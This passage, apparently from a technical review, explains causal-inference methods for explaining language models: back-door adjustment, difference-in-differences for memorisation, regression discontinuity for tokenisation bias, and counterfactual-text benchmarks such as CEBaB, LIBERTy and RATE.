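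These figures are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main annotations with human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, then classified the same claims independently. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance. Agreement was 0.66 on the level of the method but only 0.56 on both the level of the wording and the size of the gap. The proportion of claims classified as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The models were probably trained on much the same literature, so even good agreement would not prove that their classifications were right.

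The rate also depends on how words are coded. "The circuit", for example, may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 gaps that rested only on such conventions, the rate fell to 47.0%. They coded "may encode" the same as "encodes" because, they argue, hedges get lost when others cite a paper. The meaning of "encodes" is also uncertain, since their annotation rules put it at the highest level but the paper's checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an association. Coding it as an association would produce fewer gaps.

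The audit suggests that in many papers on the internals of models, perhaps a third to two thirds of the causal-sounding claims could lead a reader to believe more than the experiments established. The audit is not evidence that the experiments were wrong, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly warn against citing it that way.

### What correlations are good for

An association is enough for some purposes. A company that wants to flag dangerous requests can train a probe on its model's activations. The correlation must hold for future requests, but the model itself need not use the direction that the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues praise a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes in production for claiming only that probes may be promising as monitors and that they can fail to generalise.

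Causes matter when conditions change, because a correlation that rests on a confounder lasts only as long as the confounder behaves the same way. For example, if a probe for deception actually responds to formal language, it will work until deceptive users start writing casually. Researchers can't predict when that will happen from the probe's accuracy on past data.

Researchers also use correlations to decide where to experiment. A large model has too many activations to change one by one, so they use probes to narrow the search. Elazar and colleagues make probing the first step of their method because there is no point in deleting a property that isn't there. A failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If no classifier could recover a property from a layer, the later layers could not get it from there either. A failed linear probe doesn't quite establish that no classifier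 could, because the network might store the property in a form that only a more complicated classifier can read.

Correlations can refute a causal diagram without any intervention. Suppose a researcher claims that a CV's education section affects a model's verdict only through activation H (education → H → verdict). By d-separation, education and verdict must then be independent among CVs with the same value of H. If the model accepts 60% of applicants with a degree and 40% of those without at the same value of H, and the difference is too large to be chance, the diagram is wrong. There must be another path between education and the verdict, such as a direct influence or a common cause.

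For this test, the researcher has to hold H itself fixed. If they hold fixed a probe's imperfect reading of H instead, some dependence will remain even if the diagram is right. The data must also contain CVs that differ in education but share the same H. In the two imaginary networks, H was high exactly when the request mentioned a weapon, so the log contained no requests that differed in this respect but shared the same H, and it could not have been used to refute either account. A diagram that passes the test may still be wrong because, as Park and Lee note, observational data generally do not determine a unique causal diagram.

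## When can observed data reveal a cause without an experiment?

With a causal diagram, we can sometimes calculate the effect of an intervention from records in which nobody intervened. The effect is then identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. This is rarely worth the trouble for a phrase in a CV, where an experiment is easy to run, but it is more useful for training data, where an experiment requires retraining the model.

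### The back-door criterion

When X and Y correlate, part of the correlation may come from paths that begin with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Pearl calls these back-door paths. His back-door criterion states which set of variables Z an investigator can hold fixed to remove that part and keep the effect of X on Y:

- No variable in Z is a direct or indirect effect of X.
- Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y, by the rules of d-separation.

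If Z meets both conditions, the adjustment formula gives the effect of setting X to x:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

To apply it, we sort the cases into groups with the same z and find how often y occurs among the cases with X = x in each group. We then average these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The raw rate P(y | x) averages the same rates but weights each group by its share of the cases with X = x. The two results can differ when the mix of groups among those cases differs from the mix in the whole population.

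In the earlier drug example, resistance to the disease confounds treatment and survival, and a hospital may be unable to measure it. The only back-door path is D ← H ← R → S, and adjusting for hypertension (H) blocks it. Among treated patients, everyone with hypertension survives and 1.64% of the others do. Since 23.75% of all patients have hypertension, the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25. This is the survival rate we calculated from the full equations, and the hospital can obtain it without knowing who is resistant.

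The calculation works only because doctors depart from their usual rule 10% of the time. If they never gave the drug to patients without hypertension, the hospital would have no record of what happens to those patients when they get it. Every group must contain cases with each value of X, a requirement statisticians call overlap.

### One table, two answers

Suppose a language model screens 400 CVs, half of which mention a career gap. Assume that a CV mentions a gap if and only if the applicant had one.

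| | Senior applicants | Junior applicants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 40 of 50 invited (80%) | 30 of 150 invited (20%) | 70 of 200 invited (35%) |
| No gap | 120 of 150 invited (80%) | 10 of 50 invited (20%) | 130 of 200 invited (65%) |

The model invites applicants with a gap 30 percentage points less often than applicants without one. Whether the gap causes this difference depends on how the gap is related to seniority.

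Seniority may be a confounder. Perhaps junior staff work on short contracts and so have more breaks between jobs, which gives the diagram gap ← seniority → invitation. Seniority then meets the back-door criterion. Half of applicants are senior, so the formula gives an invitation rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% both with and without a gap, which means the gap has no effect.

Seniority may instead be a mediator. Perhaps people who spent time out of work missed promotions, which gives gap → seniority → invitation. Seniority is then an effect of the gap, so adjusting for it would violate the criterion's first condition. This diagram has no back-door path, so the raw difference is the total effect, and a gap lowers the chance of an invitation by 30 points. The direct effect, the part that does not pass through seniority, is zero.

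If seniority is a mediator, adjusting for it will hide the effect of career gaps on the model's predictions. If it is a confounder, the analyst has to adjust for it, or the model will seem to penalise gaps when it doesn't. Both diagrams fit the table perfectly, but more detailed records might help the analyst choose between them. A gap can't affect an applicant's seniority before the gap, so an analyst with dated job titles could adjust for that earlier seniority.

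Under both diagrams, deleting the line that mentions the gap should not change the verdict on the applicant, because the job titles stay the same. A regulator asking the broader question of whether people who take career breaks lose out still has to choose between the diagrams.

### Word counts and factual answers

Explaining an output by the training data raises the same problem. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago", it may simply be naming the place that appeared most often near his name. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used back-door adjustment to test this kind of explanation without retraining. They considered three ways in which the training text might lead a model to an answer:

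- The model saw that exact sentence.
- The answer is the one that most often goes with the wording, such as "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- The answer is the one that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the question is.

The causal diagram in Elazar and colleagues' study starts with facts about the world and ways of wording them. These determine which words appear together and which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training data, which affects the model's predictions through its weights. The fact that Edmonton is the capital of Alberta is a common cause because it makes the sentence "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" more likely to appear in Wikipedia and also leads to other sentences from which a model could learn the answer. To estimate the effect of the exact sentence, Elazar and colleagues adjusted for the fact, the wording and the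 number of sentences that mention both places. They compared prompts whose sentence had appeared in the training data with paraphrases that had not. In the Edmonton case, the model answered "Alberta" to both, so the exact sentence made no difference.

For the third explanation, they also wrote prompts that need a different answer. In the training text, Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042. The model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

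The researchers tested 32 models that fill in a missing word: two versions of BERT, 25 copies of the smaller version trained from different random starting points, four sizes of a related model called ALBERT, and a version of RoBERTa, another related model, that they trained themselves. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points. For example, 18.54 in the last column means that BERT-base is 18.54 points more likely to give an answer because that answer appears with the subject most often, instead of next most often.

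| Model | Exact sentence | Wording and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 copies of BERT-base (average) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.24 to 6.32 | 3.10 to 8.15 | 13.95 to 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |
| The same designs with random weights | −0.77 to 0.08 | −3.52 to 3.58 | −0.12 to 0.48 |

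The random-weight models had learned nothing from the data, so their true effects are zero. Yet their estimates for wording reach about 3.5 points in either direction, as large as the 3.10 points for the smallest ALBERT. The estimates for subject and answer are much more convincing, and they vary a lot by type of question. In the 25 copies, the average effect was 57.64 points for capital cities and 1.93 for places of birth.

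All of this assumes that the researchers measured every common cause of the word counts and the predictions. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable, and they left for later work the question of how large a hidden confounder would have to be to change the results. Their adjustment is also coarse, because they sorted the counts into five ranges. The counts for Paris with France and Paris with Germany both fall into the top range, above 1,000, although the first is ten times the second. Some of the apparent effect of being the most frequent companion could therefore come from other sentences that state the fact. This is unlikely to explain most of the effect, because a hypothetical model that always gives the correct answer would show an effect of only 0.23 points in this test.

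It is also unclear what intervention the last column describes. We would have to add a great many sentences about Paris and some other country, so that France was no longer the country mentioned most often with Paris, while keeping the number of times Paris and France appear together in the same range. The effect might depend on the content of the added sentences.

### Checking the counts by retraining

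In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found a similar correlation and then ran an experiment. For each of many trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand.

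Kandpal and colleagues hypothesize that training documents affect a model's weights, which in turn affect its answer (documents → weights → answer). The obvious confounder is difficulty, since questions about obscure people may be harder for reasons unrelated to the number of documents. The researchers checked for this by measuring human accuracy, which was highest on the questions with the fewest documents. But the human participants had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy reflects how hard the answer was to find in a text, which may have little to do with how hard it is to recall.

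The retraining experiment is better evidence. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of one of these questions, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many documents but hardly changed on questions with few, which the first model usually got wrong anyway.

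The experiment cuts the arrow from difficulty to document count, because Kandpal and colleagues decided which documents to delete. But the deletion was imprecise. Of 300 matched documents they read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Deleting all the matches removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. In response, they looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. But the general decline affects those questions too, so some of the fall in accuracy may have nothing to do with the facts in the deleted documents.

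An average effect across thousands of questions may also explain little about any one of them. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) counted phrases ending in the correct answer in 25.7 billion tokens from the training mixture of OLMo-7B, another open model. It used these counts to predict how the model's preference for the correct answer changed between 83 billion and 2,457 billion tokens of training. The best predictor was the rarity of the answer, possibly because the model had already learned the most common facts by 83 billion tokens. But rarity accounted for only about 2% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained, so it is a weak explanation of why this model improved on one fact and not on another.

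Later work makes the intervention more precise. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) restart training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. They choose test questions that show the behaviour of interest, find documents in the next stretch of training data that might be responsible, edit them, and repeat training on only that stretch. Comparing the new checkpoint with the original shows the effect of the edits. In one case study they separate subjects from answers that had appeared with them, and in another they swap the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions.

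Their results partly support the earlier correlational work, but the usual methods of finding relevant documents did not fully explain the models' knowledge or bias. A small effect in this design is hard to interpret because the researchers may have edited the wrong documents, or the model may have learned the fact before the checkpoint from which they restarted training. The method also needs the training data in its original order and the internal state of the training program, which few developers publish.

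Costs may fall further if researchers share training runs. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes several experiments on training data within a single run. One experiment's changes could affect another's outcome, which would add arrows to the causal diagram between experiments that the analysis assumes are separate. The paper reports that the experiments had a limited effect on the model's training and performance overall.

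### Memorisation and the difference-in-differences design

To correct for the general decline in Kandpal and colleagues' second model, we could subtract the fall in accuracy on questions whose documents remained from the fall on questions whose documents were removed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. They use it, for example, to compare the change in employment in a region that raised its minimum wage with the change in a region that did not.

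*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) uses difference-in-differences to measure how much a model memorises its training texts, without retraining the model. It defines memorisation as the difference between how well the model predicts a text after training on it and how well the model would have predicted that text had it not trained on it. The second quantity is counterfactual, because the model did train on the text.

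Three things affect how well a model predicts a text: how predictable the text is, how much the model has learned about language in general, and whether the model has trained on that text. If the choice of training texts was not random, their predictability may also have affected whether the model trained on them, which opens a back-door path. Lesci and colleagues compare a batch of training texts with held-out texts that the model never trained on, before and after the model sees the batch:

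memorisation = (after − before, trained texts) − (after − before, held-out texts)

Each term is an average log-probability, measured in nats. A gain of one nat multiplies a text's probability by about 2.7. Suppose the average rises from −5,040 to −5,000 for the trained texts and from −5,200 to −5,175 for the held-out texts. The estimate is then 40 − 25 = 15 nats. Comparing only the final values would give 175 nats, mostly because the trained texts were easier to begin with.

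The inference assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the batch, its average on those texts would have changed by the same amount as its average on the held-out texts. The two groups need not be equally predictable. The inference also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This can fail in economics, because employers may react to a law before it takes effect. The assumption is much safer for a language model, whose weights at step 10,000 cannot depend on a batch it sees at step 20,000.

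The researchers studied Pythia, a family of eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published the order of the training data and a checkpoint for every thousand steps. The analysis used 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts, and covered the first pass through the data.

Larger models memorised more and forgot less. The smallest had no detectable memory of a batch at later checkpoints. Texts from early in training had the largest immediate effect, but by the end of the pass the models retained the most from the texts they had seen last. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this is due to the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights and which the developers lowered during training. Under this explanation, the large early steps imprint a text strongly and then overwrite it. Pythia's developers had earlier found that a text's position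 made no difference, perhaps because they measured memorisation differently. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) independently supports the finding about size. It describes a test for traces of the order in which a model saw its training texts, and these traces were much clearer in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights than in smaller ones.

Parallel trends would fail if the two groups contained different kinds of text. For example, if the held-out texts included more computer code, and the model's predictions of code improved quickly late in training, the estimate of memorisation would be too low. Pythia's developers shuffled their data, so a large difference of this kind is unlikely. It would be a serious concern for a model whose developers put their best data last. The method also gives only averages over batches. It can show that a model memorises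 recent texts more strongly, but a newspaper that wants to know why the model reproduced one article needs the effect of training on that article.

If chance alone decides which texts are held out, no back-door path exists, and comparing trained and held-out texts directly is enough. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such a split to study copyright in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*. The creators of Pythia's training data had repeated some sources that they considered better, such as Wikipedia, up to three times. The creators had also split documents between training and testing at random, so Wei and colleagues could study how this repetition affected memorisation as if they had run an experiment. The choice of which sources to include was not random, so Wei and colleagues describe their evidence on it as correlational.

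### Tokenisation and the regression discontinuity design

Some causes never have the overlap that adjustment requires. For example, a tokeniser divides text into tokens. If its vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads the word as one token, and otherwise as two, such as "he" and "llo". We might ask whether this changes the probability the model assigns to the word. Comparing words inside the vocabulary with words outside it would be misleading, because frequency is a confounder (vocabulary ← frequency → probability).

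A common way to build a vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. A token's rank in this sequence completely determines whether it enters the vocabulary. We therefore can't adjust for rank, because no rank has some tokens inside the vocabulary and others outside.

A regression discontinuity design compares cases just on either side of such a cutoff. If the limit is 32,000, the tokens ranked 31,990 and 32,010 are almost equally frequent, but the model has only the first. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, fitted the equation

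Y = f(rank) + ψW

to tokens near the cutoff. Y is the average log-probability that the model gives to the token's characters, and f is a smooth function, in this case a straight line. W is 1 for tokens in the vocabulary and 0 for the rest, so ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. The crucial assumption is continuity: without the cutoff, Y would have changed smoothly with rank. Any jump must then come from the vocabulary.

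Lesci and colleagues trained their own models because developers rarely publish which tokens would have been added to the vocabulary next. In a small model with 57 million weights (not counting those that represent the vocabulary), the average log-probability of strings was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. This jump of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string roughly 17 times more probable. In a model with 850 million weights, the jump was about 1 nat, or 2.7 times, much the same as in one with 340 million. The jump fell sharply over the first 2,000 training steps and then slowly grew, although they prove that a perfect model would have none. They suggest that the jump could help explain why language models tend to prefer outputs with fewer tokens.

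Continuity would fail if something else changed at rank 32,000. This is hard to imagine, because the developers choose the cutoff beforehand and nothing about the language changes there. The choice of f is a greater risk, since fitting a straight line to a curve can produce a false jump. The estimates were unstable with fewer than 500 tokens on each side but stable from about 1,000, and more flexible curves gave similar results. Strictly, the effect applies only to tokens near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. It might be different for a word as common as "the", although the researchers think the nearly flat trend on both sides suggests that it extends further. They tested only English, and all their models were far smaller than those used today.

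Dates can serve as cutoffs too. To test methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, researchers need texts that were in the data and otherwise similar texts that were not. *SoK* (2024), a critical review of such methods, considers research papers published close to the date when the developers stopped collecting data. Topics and vocabulary change little from month to month, so papers from just before that date should resemble papers from just after it. Researchers need enough papers near the cutoff, and they need to know the correct date, which may be long before the model's release. If they assume too early a date, some of the papers they treat as unseen were in the training data, and the measured difference between seen and unseen papers will be too small.

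## How does editing the input text measure what a concept does to the output?

Running a model on an edited CV takes much less compute than retraining the model, but the edited CV is hard to write. An applicant's education affects her job titles, her dates, her vocabulary and which achievements she emphasizes. Someone has to write the CV she would have sent with a different education, and any difference that doesn't result from the change in education will affect the measurement.

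### The causal concept effect

In 2019 Yash Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect (CaCE). If f(X) is a model's output for a text X, and a concept C can take the values c and c′, then

CaCE(c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

where E stands for the average over all the texts that some process produces. The individual version (ICaCE) concerns one text x:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′), U = u] − f(x)

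Here u stands for the background terms behind x, such as the author's habits and circumstances, which stay the same. For a classifier, the effect has one number for each label. Suppose that adding sensitivity to light to a patient's complaint changes the probabilities of migraine, sinusitis and influenza from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ICaCE is then +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1.

Measuring the effect takes four steps:

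1. Name the concept and the change, for example gender, from female to male.
2. Decide which other concepts must stay the same and which may change as a result.
3. Write the new text, or find an existing one that can stand in for it.
4. Run the model on both texts and subtract. For the CaCE, average the differences over many texts.

The second step determines which effect the other steps measure. In the invented hiring process of Toker and colleagues, education is a whole number from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), which they get by rounding

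0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise

The dataset codes a Hispanic woman between 33 and 44 as race 1, age group 1 and gender 0. With an average noise term of 0.35, her score is 1.15, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Changing gender to 1 and keeping the noise the same raises the score to 1.55, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. A rewrite of her CV that also changes whatever gender affects therefore describes a man with a master's degree. Comparing the outputs for the original and this rewrite gives the total effect of gender. A rewrite that changes only the signs of gender in the CV, and keeps the bachelor's degree, gives the direct effect.

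An applicant who suspects that the model marked her down for being a woman needs the direct effect, while someone studying how unequal access to education affects hiring needs the total effect. To measure either one, we hold confounders fixed. For example, we keep age the same when we change education.

### From erased concepts to edited reviews

Computers were still poor at rewriting texts in 2021, so CausaLM, a method that Amir Feder and colleagues published that year, changed the network's representation of the text instead. It trained a second version of the language model with one extra task that penalised it for retaining the concept and another that made it keep information about a likely confounder. The estimated effect was the difference between the two versions' predictions. The method can only estimate the effect of removing a concept, so it could compare a review that praises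 the food with one that doesn't mention food, but not with one that complains about it. It also compares two separately trained networks, so some of the difference may come from the training rather than the concept.

Nobody could tell how well such methods worked without known effects to compare them with. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the missing texts by editing 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit was meant to change only what the review conveyed about the food, the service, the ambiance or the noise. This gave 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

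Human raters also gave each text one to five stars. Changing a complaint about the food to praise raised their ratings by an average of 1.84 stars. It raised the ratings predicted by a version of BERT trained on such reviews by an average of 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT had captured the real-world effects. Food did affect both sets of ratings more than service, but the effect of service was about 45% larger in BERT's predictions than in the human ratings.

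They then scored six explanation methods by how far each method's predicted effect was from the measured ICaCE. They used three distances, one for the direction of the effect, one for its size and one for both. They also added a simple baseline, known in causal inference as matching. To predict the effect of changing the food to bad, it finds another real review with bad food and the same labels for service, ambiance and noise, and takes the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews.

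Most of the methods, including CausaLM, did worse than the baseline. Only INLP and S-Learner equalled the best result on any of the distances. INLP repeatedly deletes probe directions, a technique *Amnesic Probing* also uses, and S-Learner predicts the model's output from the concept labels with a simple regression. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline was given the direction of the concept's change and predicted labels for all four aspects, while CausaLM had neither. Even so, the result counts against the methods that use the network's internals but did worse than a search through old reviews.

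### Let a language model write the counterfactual

Once language models could follow instructions, they could replace the crowdworkers. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) gave a model the original text, the change they wanted and a list of confounders to keep fixed. They could also name the mediators in the prompt and note that these might change. To measure the direct effect, an investigator adds the mediators to the list of things to keep fixed.

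On the restaurant reviews, this method best predicted the measured effects across 24 concept changes and five explained models. But it needs a new text for every question, so Gat and colleagues also trained a network to find good matches among existing texts. The network learned to place each text close to ChatGPT's rewrites of it and to texts with the same confounders, and far from rewrites that had changed the wrong thing. It was up to a thousand times faster than generating new texts and predicted the effects better than the other matching methods. Averaging over several matches or several rewrites improved every method they tried.

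Gat and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for counterfactuals. They call an explanation order-faithful if it ranks concept changes in the order of their true effects, a minimal condition for faithfulness that Toker and colleagues later adopted. They prove that explanations from approximate counterfactuals always meet this condition. But for any method that uses only observed data, they can add a hidden confounder to the process and construct a model for which the method gets the order wrong.

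The guarantee for counterfactuals is limited because its proof assumes that the average output for the approximate counterfactuals equals the average output under the real intervention. This assumption fails if a rewriter also corrects spelling whenever it changes the tone and the explained model's output depends on spelling.

### Texts written from known equations

A crowdworker's edit is also a guess about what the author would have written. LIBERTy (Toker and colleagues, January 2026) replaces that guess with a defined process, in which the same equations and background terms produce both texts of each pair. GPT-4o writes the texts and always picks the most likely token, because random choices would add unrecorded background terms that differed within a pair.

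The three tasks have different causal structures. The workplace violence data are interviews with fictional nurses. Their causal diagram comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and almost every concept in it affects the risk directly. In the CV data, race, gender and age affect the applicant's quality only through education, experience and the other qualifications. In the disease data, the arrows run from the illness to the symptoms. The texts average more than 300 words, and each test set contains between 932 and 1,317 pairs.

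For every pair, Toker and colleagues compare the explanation with the measured ICaCE in two ways. Error distance is the mean of the three distances used in the restaurant benchmark, and 0 is perfect. Order-faithfulness compares the effects of two concept changes, such as a different education and a different age. It is the proportion of possible labels for which the explanation and the measured effects agree on which change raises the label's probability more, so 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.5 if ties are rare. Order-faithfulness suits methods whose scores have no natural unit.

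The models whose predictions were explained were three small ones trained on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and two that were only given instructions (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). All are well behind current models. The first two columns of numbers are averages over the five models and three tasks.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error distance, explaining DeBERTa | Error distance, explaining GPT-4o |
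|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match on activations of a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Match on predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Match on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Match on general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Match on activations of an untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
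| Rewrite by a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Erase the concept from the activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | not tested |

Matching on the activations of a network trained for the task did best. Toker and colleagues suggest that such a network learns which differences between texts matter for the label. Two CVs with similar qualifications but different family anecdotes end up close together, as a good match requires.

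However, its lead depends heavily on the model being explained. The matching network is a DeBERTa trained to predict the label. When the explained model is too, the two are nearly the same network, and the method's error distance is less than half that of the next best method. For GPT-4o, the lead shrinks to 0.04. On the CV task, rewriting had the smallest error for GPT-4o (0.43, against 0.50 for the best matching method), although it was the worst at ranking the effects.

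Rewriting had performed best on the restaurant reviews but came close to last here. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were written. Crowdworkers made small edits to short reviews, and language models edit in much the same way, so the restaurant benchmark partly rewards imitating human editors. The results on a second dataset that Gat and colleagues built, which contains opinions on topics such as abortion, fit this explanation. GPT-4 wrote the reference texts for that dataset, and the results resembled those on the restaurant reviews.

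The methods also differ in how much they could learn about the process that generated the data. The matching methods search among texts that the equations generated, and the better ones also train on such texts. Gemini saw none of them, so it had to guess how far a change in gender would shift an education level that follows a made-up formula. Guessing wrong is not a serious flaw in a rewriting method. A careful edit is the right comparison for an auditor who asks what the model does with a CV that differs only in gender, whereas the benchmark's total effects also include the changes that gender causes in other attributes, such as education.

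The benchmark may also slightly understate what rewriting can do. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and kept the one that listed confounders and mediators, which they call the best. But in their results, a different prompt, "Fix All", had a smaller error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). Despite its name, that prompt lists all the concepts and allows the rewriter to adjust them. Switching prompts would not have changed the overall ranking, because the best matching method is far ahead on the same models.

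For someone auditing a model, the errors can matter more than the averages suggest. The three concepts that most affected GPT-4o's verdicts on CVs were work experience, education and race. Both the best matching method and rewriting left race out of their top three: matching gave education, work experience and age, while rewriting gave education, work experience and socioeconomic status.

### Is GPT-4o insensitive to race, gender and age?

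Because the pairs are available, Toker and colleagues could also measure effects on the models' output directly. For each change, they added up the absolute changes in the label probabilities, so a score of 0.4 means that 20 percentage points of probability moved from some labels to others. They calculated the true effect the same way, using the real label in the SCM.

| Task and concept | True effect | Qwen-2.5, trained on the task | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
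|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVs: race | 0.636 | 0.522 | 0.374 | 0.417 |
| CVs: gender | 0.369 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| CVs: age | 0.913 | 0.503 | 0.397 | 0.355 |
| CVs: education | 1.357 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 |
| CVs: certificates | 0.599 | 0.425 | 0.329 | 0.227 |
| Violence: race | 0.484 | 0.691 | 0.224 | 0.724 |
| Violence: gender | 1.271 | 1.314 | 0.227 | 0.594 |
| Violence: age | 1.154 | 1.045 | 0.226 | 0.300 |
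| Violence: department | 1.232 | 1.308 | 0.227 | 1.203 |
| Violence: licence | 0.572 | 0.656 | 0.211 | 0.279 |

In these scores, GPT-4o responded to gender and age less than their true effects warranted in both tasks, even though its prompts told it to consider them. This is the basis for the suggestion that post-training has made proprietary models less sensitive to demographic concepts. The scores support a weaker claim, because GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the study and was just as unresponsive to certificates and to the type of nursing licence, which no developer has a reason to suppress. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's training included no data from these invented processes, and so gave no indication of how much each concept was supposed to matter.

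GPT-4o's response to race in the violence task was larger than the true effect. In the SCM, race influences which department a nurse works in, and each step along the race scale raises the risk by about 0.2 through the department and lowers it by 0.2 directly, so the two effects largely cancel. GPT-4o responded strongly to the department but had no way of knowing about the direct reduction. If it didn't apply that reduction, its response to race would be too large. The scores measure total effects, so they can't establish whether GPT-4o would treat two nurses differently if they differed only in race.

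Llama's scores for violence are also odd because they all fall between 0.208 and 0.227, whichever concept changes, possibly because the model was reacting to the new wording in every regenerated text. Adding up absolute values makes this worse, because random shifts up and down can't cancel as they do in the CaCE.

### Rewriting twice

Suppose we ask a language model to make a review negative and change nothing else. It will probably also correct the spelling and punctuation and rewrite clumsy sentences. If the model we are explaining gives higher scores to tidier text, the difference between its predictions for the original and the rewrite will combine the effect of sentiment with the effect of tidiness.

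Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. They studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and which developers use to train the chatbot towards answers that people prefer. Let R be the reward, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of the text y in which the attribute W has the value w. For a text that has the attribute (W = 1), the two estimates of its effect are

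single rewrite: R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

double rewrite: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

The double rewrite removes the attribute from a text, then puts it back, and compares the two rewritten versions. If the text starts without the attribute, the rewriter adds it first and then removes it. Both versions have been through the rewriter, so both are tidy.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that has no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typing errors only to the reviews that do. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, begins with a misspelt version of "It was great to see" and received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the reward to −5.6. When this version was rewritten to begin with "It", the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite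 gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

The pattern held across the dataset. As the researchers added more errors, a plain comparison of the two groups of reviews and the single rewrite both showed an increasingly negative effect, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. They also measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, using 9,374 reviews at a time and making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The plain comparison's estimate closely followed this artificial correlation, the single rewrite's drifted slightly, and the double rewrite's stayed steady.

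The correction changes some conclusions about real reward models. Developers have long worried that these models favour long answers. The plain comparison gave much larger effects of length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of this "length bias" may come from how people measured it. One reward model designed to remove the bias had improved less than it seemed, because there was less bias to remove. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

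They prove that the estimate is right on average if two assumptions hold: the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the value of the attribute.

The first assumption can fail in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a rewriter might add exclamation marks whenever it makes a review positive and remove them whenever it makes one negative. A positive review with exclamation marks would then lose them in the first rewrite and regain them in the second, so the estimated effect of sentiment would include the effect of the exclamation marks. Reber and colleagues detect unwanted changes by checking whether the twice-rewritten review gets a different reward from the original, but this check would miss the problem because the two reviews look the same. It might help to label the rewrites and discard those in which too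 many other concepts have changed, as Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do when they produce chains of counterfactuals, but only if punctuation is one of the labeled concepts.

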